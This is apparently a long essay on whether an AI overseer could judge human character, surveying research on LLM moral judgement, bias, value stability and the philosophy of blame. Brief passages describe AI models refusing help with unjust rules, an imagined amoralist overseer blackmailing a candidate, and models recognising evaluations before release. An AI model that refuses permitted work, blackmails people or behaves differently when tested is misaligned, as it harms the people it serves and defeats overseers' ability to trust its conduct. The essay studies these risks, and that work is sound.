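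Lazar is less impressed with how models treat rules. In a study he describes, people asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did for rules that deserved compliance, while Claude and Gemini were somewhat better at telling the two kinds of rules apart. An overseer that treated rules as the GPT models did might condemn a candidate for breaking an absurd one, although the study didn't test how models judge rule-breakers.

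He also reports a test of whether models' preferences are coherent. If a model ranks seven options from worst to best, then the higher an option ranks, the more often the model should choose it over an unrelated eighth option. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. An overseer with incoherent preferences might fail one candidate for a small lie and pass another despite a larger one.

The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in a *Nature* paper that good answers do not yet show moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, they distinguish giving appropriate answers from giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. Models' training data includes the standard test questions and experts' comments on them, and models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question when its format changes.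 *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the worry as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

May and his co-authors want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant features. Whether David lied on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. But if Walter were about to spend his savings on reprinting the manual, David's lie would cost Walter's family money, and a competent judge should take that into account. The 1,000-scenario study varied only irrelevant features. May does not believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

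Most earlier research did not address the questions that would settle this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or paid volunteers, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. An overseer would need to do this whenever a candidate might have an excuse.

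### Who can recognise a good moral judge?

People often like the moral advice that models give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, raters thought a language model's moral evaluations were better than those written by people. Other researchers compared a model's advice with that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. One of them, Terwiesch, finds it hard to separate the appeal of such advice from how the model delivers it, according to Scientific American. People can rate advice highly even when it is wrong. One fluent, patient and tactful answer might persuade most readers that David should have told Walter the truth, and another might persuade them that he was right to lie.

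The philosopher Sarah McGrath explains why this problem is hard to avoid in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008). Anyone can check whether a weather forecaster is good by comparing the forecasts with the weather, but there is no similar check for a supposed moral expert, whose moral judgements can only be compared with other moral judgements. If Carla and David each identify experts by seeing who agrees with them, Carla will choose people who think it was right to tell Walter the truth, and David will choose different people.

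McGrath uses this point in a wider argument that many of our moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge, because other people deny them and we have no more reason to think that those people are mistaken than that we are. If she is right, the overseer may not know that David did wrong, even if he did do wrong.

In the second experiment in *Discerning What Matters*, raters from the general public did not prefer philosophers' answers to those of other lay people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at moral reasoning, or perhaps they are better and the raters couldn't tell. Using philosophers as raters would not settle the question, because they might prefer answers like their own. Using a language model as the judge has a similar problem, which Kilov and colleagues compare to students marking each other's homework.

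One reply is to test judges on easy cases. Anyone who approves of torturing people for fun is a bad judge, and we can see that without a theory of expertise. This test rules out some judges, but Kant and the nurse would both pass it and still disagree about Walter. Other checks don't depend on any particular verdict. A good judge should get the facts right, have no stake in the outcome, and ignore things that plainly don't matter, such as the day of the week.

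Such checks can find faults even in experts' work. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' marking schemes broke MoReBench's rule that schemes should be general. Rewriting those schemes to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. People could see that the schemes broke the rule without knowing the right answer to any dilemma. But a scheme can follow the rule and still give too much weight to honesty.

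### Learning from people or departing from them

An overseer that learned its standard from people would also learn their mistakes. If it departed from their standard, they would struggle to tell whether it had improved on it. Suppose every verdict is either a pass or a fail, and people's considered verdicts are wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Three machines mark the same 100 cases.

| Machine | Agreement with people | Wrong verdicts |
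| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies people exactly | 100% | 10 |
| Is always right | 90% | 0 |
| Copies people's mistakes and adds 10 of its own | 90% | 20 |

A researcher who measured agreement would rank the copying machine first, and could not tell the best machine from the worst.

Existing models pick up the leanings of the people they learn from. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites a finding that Delphi, a model trained on several collections of moral judgements, had a liberal Western outlook that put autonomy above community and divinity. The paper also describes how training a model to please human raters can teach it to tell them what they already believe.

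Some of people's moral mistakes may be much older than any culture. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were morally correct. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution gave us our values in a similar way, we may have no good reason to trust them.

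Dale and Saad's argument about which values to give AI systems also matters for judging people. They cite philosophers who use debunking arguments against particular values, including retribution and the preference for our own species. A machine that learned from people might acquire their desire for wrongdoers to suffer. If that desire were only a product of evolution, it would be a serious fault in a judge of character.

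A machine that tried to correct such values could easily go too far. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject prejudices rooted in tribalism and then discards justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Such an overseer might fault Carla for loving her own children more than other people's. Most of us would call this a malfunction, but the overseer could answer that our confidence comes from the instincts it has learned to distrust.

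People might avoid the problem by checking the machine's reasons instead of its conclusions. Mathematicians can verify a long proof step by step, even one that none of them could have found. Moral reformers have sometimes persuaded people in a similar way, by showing them that a practice they accepted conflicted with principles they already held. Dale and Saad doubt that checking reasons would work well for debunking arguments. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises is fairly easy, but the premises involve disputed questions in ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science, which are hard to separate and check one by one.

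Debunking arguments are also controversial. One objection is that the same reasoning would undermine many beliefs besides moral ones. Dale and Saad think arguments against all of our values at once are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. An argument against retribution alone would leave other values in place, which people could use to correct the mistake.

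It is hard to train a machine to respond to these arguments as an expert would, because experts disagree and there is no uncontroversial set of good responses to imitate. Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, and that people remain able to correct them. They also suggest training a system to seek a person's approval before it takes any high-stakes action. An overseer built this way would refer a doubtful case like David's to the government. It would keep many of people's mistakes but be less likely to add disastrous ones of its own.

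Human examiners face the dilemma too. They learned their standards from fallible people, and a moral reformer may be unable to convince anyone else. The dilemma therefore does not show that a machine must be a worse judge than a person. But copies of one machine overseer could all make the same mistake about every candidate, whereas human examiners will make somewhat different mistakes and can argue with one another.

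Lazar would relax the requirement that a verdict be right. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he thinks that reasonable people disagree about deep moral questions, so he asks whether a model's answer is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. By this standard, Carla, Ben and David could all pass, and the overseer would fail only someone who, for example, laughed at Walter. This standard is easier to defend than a choice between Kant and the nurse, but it gives the overseer no way to rank the three candidates. It also does little to prevent a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the mistake would fall within the acceptable range.

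### What a verdict would mean

Philosophers also disagree about what someone is doing when they call David's lie wrong. According to moral realists, that person is stating a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, the overseer could be right about David even if every human disagreed with it. Realism also makes the problems of calibration and debunking especially hard, because people would need some reason to believe that the overseer had found facts they had missed.

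According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standard of some person or group. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. Nobody could debunk etiquette by explaining where it came from, because people's attitudes make it correct. An overseer could learn a group's standard much as a visitor learns its table manners. It would then have to say whose standard it was using, since David might be dishonest by the department's standard and kind by his family's.

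Even if morality depends on people's attitudes, people can still make moral mistakes. On one view that Dale and Saad discuss, the moral facts are whatever people's moral views would settle into after fully informed reflection. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong is mistaken if that belief would not survive such reflection. The overseer could be mistaken about David in the same way, and so could everyone who agreed with it.

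Expressivists think that calling the lie wrong primarily expresses an attitude towards it, such as disapproval. Some of them, known as quasi-realists, argue that we can still call moral judgements true or mistaken. If the overseer has no attitudes, it cannot express disapproval of David. It could still report that most people in his department would disapprove of what he said to Walter, and the government could check that by asking them.

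## Whether a judge of character must have values of its own

An overseer that only reports what David's colleagues would disapprove of doesn't have to disapprove of anything itself. A machine could perhaps detect dishonesty without valuing honesty, just as a smoke alarm detects fire without having any values.

### What a detector leaves out

The overseer has a much harder task than the alarm, but researchers can still check whether it sorts people correctly without knowing what it cares about.

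But suppose the overseer can send Anna one of two letters. The first says that, given her test result, there is a 30% chance she would abuse the post. The second says that she has wronged the other candidates and owes them an explanation. Anna can dispute the 30% figure, as she might a medical test. She can dispute the accusation too, but she can also offer an excuse, apologise, or ask what gives the overseer the right to make it. By accusing her, the overseer holds her answerable for what she did, which is what judgement adds to detection.

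On some theories of blame, the gap is small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart treated blame as a kind of grading that also implies the person was morally responsible. Gary Watson agrees that people can make such judgements without emotion, but regards them as only one of the ways we blame. If Smart is right, an overseer that graded Anna's conduct correctly and recognised that she was responsible for it would have blamed her, even if it felt nothing.

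Other philosophers think blaming someone involves more than grading them. Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that blame still has no agreed definition, but they suggest that its core is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on a belief that the person is blameworthy. A machine might have something like the belief without the aversion.

David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Anna's cheating is attributable to her if it reflects her character. She is answerable for it if others can ask for her reasons, and accountable if they can fairly resent it or penalise her. On this view, a detector could establish that the cheating was attributable to Anna without settling whether she is answerable or accountable for it. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues against this division. She thinks attributing the cheating to Anna, in the sense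 that matters morally, already means regarding her as owing a justification for it.

### Answering to people and being managed by them

The best-known account of holding people answerable is P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone steps on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if they did it by accident while trying to help you, but you will resent it far more. Strawson counts resentment, gratitude and forgiveness among the reactive attitudes, which are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference other people show us.

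Some pleas remove resentment by excusing a particular act. If Anna didn't realise what the file was, she did nothing to resent, but she is still a fully responsible person. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", give us reason to see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We can negotiate with people we see this way, but we can't really reason with them.

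Strawson says people sometimes take this attitude towards ordinary adults, such as to escape the strains of a relationship or to help them make policy. He thinks humans can't keep it up for long. An AI overseer might never take any other attitude. It would then treat Anna purely as a risk to manage, which may be all a government wants from a security check.

A machine that feels no resentment might still be able to judge people. An examination board can find a candidate guilty of cheating without anybody on it getting angry, and Strawson himself says that moral condemnation allows some detachment. A better sign of whether the overseer is judging people or only managing risk is how it responds to explanations of what they did. Suppose Anna has an incurable illness that makes her act on impulse, and she used the answers during an attack. A risk manager would exclude her because it could happen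 again. A judge might exclude her too, but wouldn't blame her. Suppose instead that she cheated out of greed, but has since retired and will never hold another post. The risk manager would lose interest in her, while a judge would still think she owed the other candidates an apology.

An overseer could respond to explanations as a judge does, at least outwardly. But most philosophers who write about machines and blame doubt that machines can take part in such relationships. They usually ask whether people can blame machines. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that blaming them is irrational and morally wrong. Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, thinks people are right to take the objective attitude even towards AI systems that behave like agents. Williams (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, says this will change only when machines can reason with us and help shape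 our shared moral norms. Williams thought ChatGPT could only pretend to do this, because it lacked the necessary understanding, consistency and embodied experience.

This matters for the overseer because someone who holds another person answerable must normally answer to that person in return. If Carla blames David for lying to Walter, he can accuse her of being unfair, and she has to answer him. If Anna can only treat the overseer as equipment, it is hard to see how it could hold her answerable. Language models have become much better at discussing moral cases since 2023, which weakens Williams's doubt about their understanding. The point about embodied experience still stands, though it is less clear why a judge would need a body.

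In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) reach a similar conclusion about what machines say. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something is an action, and that people who assert things have to stand behind their words. If machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't do this. The words "Anna is dishonest" on the overseer's screen would then be like a thermometer reading, which can be accurate but isn't an assertion. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow argues that the force of a moral claim also depends on the life of whoever makes it. Anna might listen to a teacher who once gave up a prize rather than cheat to win it, whereas the overseer has never given up anything.

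The government could adopt the overseer's verdict as its own and answer for it, which would give Anna somebody to argue with. But the government would then be the judge, and the overseer its tool. The overseer would still need to choose its words carefully, because Anna might hear an accusation in a bare statement of risk. Briggs argues in *Blame, What is it Good For?* that social robots need to reason about blame partly so that they don't imply it by accident and seem rude.

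### The right to blame

Anna could also challenge the overseer's standing by replying, "Who are you to blame me?" As Todd (2019) points out in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, more evidence that she cheated wouldn't answer this challenge, because she isn't denying her guilt.

Todd discusses four conditions that philosophers have placed on blamers. They must not be hypocrites, they must not be involved in the wrong themselves, they must have good reason to believe the person is blameworthy, and the matter must be their business.

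The overseer can fairly easily meet the conditions that a judge have good evidence and that the matter be its business. It recorded Anna using the answers, so it has good reason to blame her for that, though one test is not enough to blame her for a dishonest character. The government has also made the examination the overseer's business. The overseer would have a weaker claim to criticise Ben for constantly interrupting his wife. Todd thinks these conditions don't concern moral standing in the strict sense. A friend who should stay out of Ben's marriage may still be right to feel silently indignant.

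Hypocrisy is more of a problem, because the overseer deceived four people to find out which of them was dishonest. In a 2010 paper that Todd examines, R. Jay Wallace argues that blaming someone commits us to examining our own conduct just as critically. He argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval, and that hypocrites protect their own interest while disregarding that of the people they blame, which treats those people as less than equals.

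The overseer could examine its own conduct in a practical sense, by recording every deception, publishing its reasons and accepting correction. But if it has no interest in avoiding disapproval, it can't favour its own interest over Anna's, so Wallace's objection to hypocrites doesn't apply to it. This doesn't qualify it to judge people, since the objection doesn't apply to a thermometer either. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends a related theory, that hypocrites lose standing because they make exceptions for themselves, which implicitly denies the moral equality that standing depends on. On this theory, an overseer might lack standing simply because it and Anna may not be moral equals.

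Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller take up a challenge from the philosopher Macalester Bell. Many moral faults don't take away a person's right to blame others, so a theory has to explain why hypocrisy does. Todd answers that hypocrites aren't committed to the value they accuse others of violating. Commitment requires endorsing the value as a real one and having at least some motivation to act on it.

Todd illustrates this with three shopkeepers who are furious with a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops. Sebastian has often set out to steal, but each time his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel would like to steal but has no car and lives too far from any suitable shop. Todd thinks none of them has standing to blame the shoplifter, because only luck separates Sebastian and Samuel from Simon.

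If Todd is right, a machine that values nothing has no standing to blame anyone, and one that seems to have values might not have standing either. An overseer that has never told a selfish lie may be committed to honesty, or, like Samuel, it may never have had the opportunity to tell one.

Anna can also complain that the overseer planted the file. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people can't condemn an act if they share responsibility for it, for instance by ordering it or providing the means. Todd disagrees. He imagines a Nazi camp commander who secretly opposes the regime and has to order somebody to check the fence. The commander picks the guard he thinks is most likely to let escaping prisoners go, but the guard raises the alarm and the prisoners die. Todd thinks the commander can still blame the guard, because he was committed to saving the prisoners. By the same reasoning,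 the overseer could blame Anna for using the file if it cared about honesty and hoped she would leave the file alone, but not if it wanted her to cheat.

A gentler example from Matt King supports the opposite conclusion. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to a wonderful ice cream shop, then scolds him for having ice cream. King thinks Charlie is badly placed to blame Linus, even if Charlie did nothing wrong and reasonably expected him to resist. Todd replies that the choice of restaurant suggests Charlie doesn't care enough about Linus's goal. But Charlie may care a great deal and believe that Linus needs to practise resisting temptation. *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame* argues that people's standing to blame can be open to challenge even when they aren't at fault. If so, anyone who tempts people as a test may have less standing to blame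 those who give in, even if the tester sincerely hoped they would pass.

An overseer can detect wrongdoing even if it has no standing to blame anyone. Standing affects who may blame Anna, not whether she cheated. One thief can correctly identify another, and a hypocrite's accusation can be true. A government can therefore use an accurate report from such an overseer, as long as it doesn't present the report as a reproach.

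Todd describes a different kind of standing that does bear on accuracy. If a film critic praises a film that everyone later recognises as a disaster, she damages her reputation as a judge of films, and admitting the mistake won't immediately restore it. Similarly, if the overseer cleared an obvious liar, people would have reason to doubt its next verdict. It could rebuild their trust through a record of accurate verdicts, whether or not it was committed to honesty.

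### Knowing what is good without being moved by it

Philosophers call someone an "amoralist" if they sincerely judge that an act is wrong but have no inclination to avoid it. An amoralist overseer could mark every test correctly and then use the results for any purpose. It might identify David as the most honest candidate but recommend Anna, because the record of her cheating would make her easy to blackmail. Con artists also have to be good judges of character, since they need to find people who will trust them.

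The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A highly intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal, and study human morality only to predict who would try to stop it. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals a trained machine is likely to have.

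Others have argued that full moral understanding motivates a person to act on it. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two options. McDowell thought that no set of rules could replace a kind person's sensitivity. He held that anyone who saw a situation just as a kind person does would be moved as that person is, so someone who isn't moved has missed something about the situation.

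In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares the amoralist to people blind from birth who use a machine to feel the colours of objects through their skin. They might call ripe tomatoes "red" as reliably as anyone else, but philosophers disagree about whether they would fully understand the word. Philosophers would likewise disagree about whether an amoralist overseer knew that blackmail was wrong or only knew that people call it wrong.

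This disagreement gives the government little reassurance. If full understanding does motivate, then an overseer that blackmailed Anna never fully understood that blackmail was wrong, but its accurate verdicts would not have revealed this beforehand. Bostrom allows that moral facts might motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but replies that a machine could lack whatever it takes to grasp them and still be excellent at achieving its goals. A stronger motive can also override a moral one. Anna may have known that cheating was wrong, and felt bad about it, while she copied the answers.

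### How stable models' values are

If an overseer needs values, it should apply the same ones to each candidate. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested how easily models' moral answers change. Fifteen models from six families answered a questionnaire of 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 0 to 5. Each model played 100 characters and answered every item ten times per character, giving 30,000 answers per model.

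Costa and colleagues first measured robustness, or how little a model's answers vary when it plays the same character repeatedly. Robustness equals 1 divided by the average standard deviation, a measure of spread. The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 108, so its answers typically varied by only about 0.01 points. The least robust models scored about 3.3, which corresponds to about 0.3 points. Model family explained almost all of the variation in robustness, and model size had no clear effect. The researchers infer that robustness depends mainly on the later stages of training, when companies shape how a model behaves.

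The models were much more alike in susceptibility, which is how much a model's answers change from one character to another. Average standard deviations ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 points. So even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, switching characters changed the answers at least 70 times as much as asking the same character again.

The researchers told the models to play these characters, so the shifts may only show that the models can act. An actor who answers a questionnaire as Lady Macbeth hasn't changed her own values. This ability is still dangerous in a judge, because a candidate could persuade the overseer to play one who admires cheating, and the overseer would then mark the test in character. High robustness doesn't prove that a model has firm values. A model that answered 3 to every question would be perfectly robust, and lowering the setting that controls randomness makes any model more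 robust.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the results with how the models handled ordinary requests. They looked for sexism by counting stereotyped words in reference letters the models wrote for men and women, and for racism by comparing the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users. They also examined the models' advice about everyday moral dilemmas.

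The models' scores on different tests were related much as people's are. For example, models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism. But the scores did not predict how the models behaved. The correlations between scores and behavior were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity. Many models also gave different answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. One small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

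Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. An overseer with such safeguards might condemn prejudice in a candidate while showing it in its own decisions. Calling it a hypocrite may overstate how closely the two habits are related. The study used only one ordinary task for each test, so other tasks might give different results. Still, it gives good reason to examine how an overseer treats people, not just ask what it values.

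Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, point out that moral competence doesn't guarantee good character. In April 2025 they gave four models a set of dilemmas, 15 times each. When a sacred value such as workers' safety conflicted with profit, the models always chose the sacred value. People find it harder to choose between two sacred values, such as safety and the environment, than between ordinary goods, such as higher pay and a shorter commute, but the models rated both kinds of choice as about equally hard. Hubbard and colleagues also report that the models chose between sacred values with more certainty than people do, though they called the choice difficult. An overseer might similarly tell David that his case was agonisingly close when nothing in how it reached its verdict reflected that.

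These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. A government would need to test the model it planned to use.

### Testing the judge

In *The Shepherd Test*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney propose assessing a very capable AI by how it treats weaker agents. The idea comes from how people treat animals, which mixes care with exploitation. The AI would live among simpler agents, with no rules about how to treat them, and be scored from 0 to 1 on each of four measures. In one example, a household robot is rewarded only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient, and it shares the home with a cleaning robot, an unreliable toy robot and a robotic pet.

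| What the test measures | What the household robot might do |
| --- | --- |
| Care that brings the AI no direct benefit | Free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck |
| Manipulation | Steer the toy robot elsewhere to reduce noise |
| Using others as mere resources | Keep the pet away from its charger for the sake of efficiency |
| Moral reasoning | Give a coherent justification for what it did |

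Bouneffouf and colleagues propose the Shepherd Test but report no results. The test is relevant to an overseer because it concerns what an agent does with power over others. But an amoralist could give an excellent justification for its conduct and score well on moral reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an AI gains nothing from an act of care, since an AI that suspects it is being tested benefits from looking kind. Bouneffouf and colleagues want the AI to face real stakes, including threats to its own survival. Testers could fake such a threat, but they would then be deceiving the AI much as the overseer deceived Anna.

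People who must judge the overseer's character before trusting it therefore face the same problem the overseer faces in judging them. They can't work out its values from its conduct without making assumptions about which of its choices are mistakes. They can't see how it would use real power over people without giving it that power. The overseer may also recognise their tests, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often seemed to do before its release. A second AI could test the first, but people would then have to judge the second AI's character.

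People have some advantages when they test a machine. They can put identical copies of it in thousands of different situations and make sure no copy remembers an earlier test. They can also examine its internal workings much more closely than the overseer could examine Anna's brain. But all the copies might share a disposition that appears only when they have real power.

You can test a smoke alarm by holding a smouldering match under it, because it responds to smoke the same way in a test as in a real fire. A government that only wants detection can try to keep its overseer as much like the alarm as possible, with few aims of its own and no power to act on its reports. If the government wants an overseer with commitments that could give it standing to blame Anna, the government also has to find out whether those commitments are good and whether the overseer will keep to them once it is in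 charge.

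## How present AI systems judge people

A government deciding whether to trust an AI overseer could start by examining how existing AI systems judge people. Researchers have given these systems descriptions of people, accounts of quarrels, social media posts and pictures of faces, then compared the systems' judgments with what people say about others or themselves.

### People made of a few sentences

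Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared how five language models and about 1,000 people made decisions that depend on trust. The five scenarios were rating a senior manager, lending money to a friend who wants to start a business, donating to a friend's new charity, choosing how many days to travel with a trip instructor, and choosing how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter.

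In each scenario, Lerman and Dover described the person to be trusted in a few sentences that suggested high or low competence, high or low benevolence (caring about others) and high or low integrity (keeping to sound principles). They also varied the person's age, gender and religion, which gave 144 versions of each person. They ran every model 12 times on every version, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 200 people took part in each scenario, and each judged one version. After making the decision, the models and the participants filled in a questionnaire about how competent, kind and principled the person seemed.

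The models' judgments mostly shifted in the same direction as people's, but by more. When the manager was described as highly competent rather than incompetent, the models' competence ratings rose by an average of 3.58 points on a five-point scale, while people's rose by 1.57. The models' decisions also matched their ratings more closely than people's did. The three traits, together with age, gender and religion, explained 84% of the variation in how long GPT-5 would leave a child with the babysitter, compared with 21% for people.

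Lerman and Dover describe the models as more rigid than people, but part of the difference comes from the study's design. The 12 answers to each description came from one model, while the human answers came from 200 people with different ideas of how long anyone should leave a child with a sitter. One person answering the same question 12 times might also look rigid.

People also showed a stronger halo effect than the models, meaning that one good quality improved their impression of the others. The descriptions combined the traits in every possible way, so a kind person was no more likely than an unkind one to have integrity. Yet people's ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the scenario. The models' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.73, and every model's was lower than people's in every scenario. The pattern was less consistent for other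 pairs of traits. For example, GPT-4o mini's ratings of competence and integrity were slightly more strongly correlated than people's for the babysitter and the trip instructor.

If an overseer has a weak halo effect, Carla's skill at her job is less likely to make it overlook a lie she tells. But if kind people tend to be more honest, people are right to infer some honesty from kindness, and a model that judges the two separately is ignoring evidence. The experiment can't show whether kind people tend to be more honest, because the people in it were fictional.

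### What a birthday is worth

The models' decisions about money also depended on the person's demographics. The table shows how the loan changed with the borrower's age, gender and religion, after adjusting for each model's ratings of how competent, kind and principled the borrower was. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Jewish, not Christian | Muslim, not Christian |
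| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | +$5,400 | +$23,200 | +$3,000* | −$6,200 |
| GPT-4o mini | +$2,700 | +$16,600 | +$1,700 | −$5,000 |
| o3-mini | +$7,300 | +$34,700 | +$13,900 | −$600* |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +$1,900 | +$10,800 | +$2,600 | −$300* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +$7,700 | +$14,500 | +$13,100 | +$900* |
| People | −$4,300* | −$4,200* | +$4,500* | +$3,700* |

These effects are large. Each extra point of integrity on a five-point scale raised GPT-5's loan by about $9,900, and being 60 instead of 20 raised it by as much as 2.3 points of integrity would. For GPT-4o mini, the same age difference was equivalent to 3.4 points. The descriptions already covered competence, but a lender might still defend some preference for older people as a guess about experience. It is hard to think of a similar defence for a preference based on religion.

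Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more biased than people. That may be true, but the human sample was small. Among the 200 people who judged the borrower, a $4,300 difference between men and women was not statistically significant, so the study could have missed human biases as large as some of the models'.

The biases also varied by scenario. The models showed hardly any when rating the manager, and mostly small ones when choosing a babysitter. But Gemini 2 Flash would spend about 18 fewer days with a trip instructor aged 60 than with one aged 20, a bias that an audit of manager ratings alone would have missed.

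The models also differed from one another. For each extra point of benevolence, o3-mini cut the loan by about $5,600, perhaps because a soft-hearted owner might run a business badly. GPT-4o mini cut it by only about $500. Two governments using different models could therefore choose different people from the same four candidates, even with the same evidence.

These findings concern how the models reach a verdict. Nobody can say whether the verdicts were correct, because the friend who wanted a loan neither repaid it nor defaulted.

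### Kinder explanations for the same act

Nobody yet knows why Carla reported the leaked answers. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) studies how models interpret a similar act. In its scenario, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either says nothing or tells the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper.

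For an earlier study, two groups, of 125 and 742 people, rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives on scales from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, and collected 1,600 sets of answers from each. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

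| What the raters saw in Dr Bauer | People | The five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| A sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| A wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| A wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Models and people both rated reporting the fraud as a sign of better character than staying silent, but they differed on why someone would report it. People thought a whistleblower was acting from duty, was no more eager to help others than a silent colleague, and was somewhat more likely to be out to harm Dr Schmitt. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help than the silent colleague, and no model showed as large an increase in its ratings of hostility as people did.

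The hostility that the models did detect also affected their character ratings less than in people. People who suspected Dr Bauer of wanting to hurt a colleague gave a lower character rating. This link was weaker in four of the five models, and almost absent in some of them.

A researcher who compared only the character ratings would have missed all of this. The motive matters to an overseer because it affects what the person will do next. If Carla reported the leak to hurt a rival, she might also use the dangerous machine against rivals. An overseer that leaned towards kind explanations might never arrange the second leak that could reveal her motive.

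Wu and Dreher told the models to answer as ordinary Germans of a given age and gender, so the results show only how well the models imitate the public. A model speaking for itself might be more suspicious. People may also be too cynical about whistleblowers, but the study cannot test this because Dr Bauer is fictional and has no real motive to compare their judgments with.

### Who asks and who tells the story

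An overseer's verdict should not depend on which official requests it. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested two small, inexpensive models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each of 12,000 conversations, the supposed user first mentioned having one of 20 jobs, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, and discussed ordinary professional matters for four messages. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one act was, such as cheating or breaking the law, from 0 to 100. The user never expressed a moral opinion, and nobody told the model to play a role.

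The ratings still shifted with the user's job. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between jobs, and Gemini's varied by 22. Community organisers received milder ratings than debt collectors. For deceiving people, the user's job accounted for 73% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's ratings and 61% of the variation in Gemini's. Ratings for killing had less room to vary, since Gemini's averaged above 99.

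The models rated acts in the abstract, so the study doesn't show that they would judge a particular cheat differently. It also had no neutral condition to show which ratings were distorted. In a trial run, even a bland conversation led the models to guess at a profession. But if an overseer behaved the same way, what happens to Anna might depend on whether the official asking about her used to be a debt collector. A government could reduce this risk by sending every case to the overseer in the same form, without saying who is asking.

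A model's judgment may also depend on who tells the story. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The chosen cases had divided human readers, whose average verdict was 3 on a scale from 1 (blame the poster) to 5 (blame the others). GPT-4o's average was 2.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also blamed the poster more than people did, but Qwen3-235B did not.

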